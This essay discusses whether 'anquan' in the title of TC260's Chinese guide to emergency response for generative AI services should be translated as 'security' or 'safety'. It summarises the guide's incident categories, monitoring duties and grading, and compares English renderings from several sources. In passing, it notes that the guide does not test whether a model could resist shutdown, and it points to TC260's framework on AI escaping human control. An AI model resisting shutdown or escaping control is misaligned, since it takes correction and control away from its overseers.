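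TC260's guide to emergency response, 生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南, is a good document to practise on. According to Digital Policy Alert, the committee opened a two-week consultation on a draft in December 2024 and adopted the guide on 15 September 2025. It released the guide a week later, and English-language writers quickly gave it several names.

The issuer, TC260, is a cybersecurity committee, and the guide belongs to a series of "cybersecurity standards practice guidelines". This makes attacks a likely subject, but TC260 has also used anquan for banned content and loss of control, so the first check provides little evidence of what the word means here.

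The words around anquan, "emergency response" (应急响应), suggest that it means security here. Companies classify incidents under GB/T 20986-2023, China's national guide to cybersecurity incidents, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). Concordia AI also found that the procedures closely follow existing cybersecurity procedures.

The list of incidents widens the subject by including banned content as well as data incidents and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories, while Concordia AI counts three. The two accounts are probably compatible, since GB/T 20986-2023 also has ten categories, including equipment failures. If TC260 reused those categories, the guide covers some ordinary accidents as well as attacks and political control.

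Companies have to monitor inputs, outputs and traffic in real time and keep libraries of test material up to date. After an incident they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and then review what went wrong. They grade each incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Because harm to society counts, a false story that spreads widely can rank as high as a serious break-in. These requirements don't include checking whether a model could resist being shut down.

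The translations differ, and none seems to be official. China Law & Practice's *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) uses "security", as do Lexis China and MLex. Werner's *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024) called the draft a "safety guide". Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) uses neither word in its headline. Its text mentions cyberattacks as well as misinformation, so "content control" covers only part of the subject.

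The closest thing to official English is in a related document, a draft that China's industry ministry and other Chinese bodies submitted in August 2026 to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its title, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), uses "security". However, USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* uses "Safety Guidelines" for another document in the series of guidelines, which advises individual users about hallucinations, bias and other limits of AI.

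"Security" is a fair translation for the emergency guide, as long as a note explains that the incidents include banned content. It might be better to leave anquan out of the English title and name the main types of incident in a subtitle, since "emergency response" already implies that something has gone wrong. TC260's governance framework is a better source for Chinese plans for an AI system that escapes human control.
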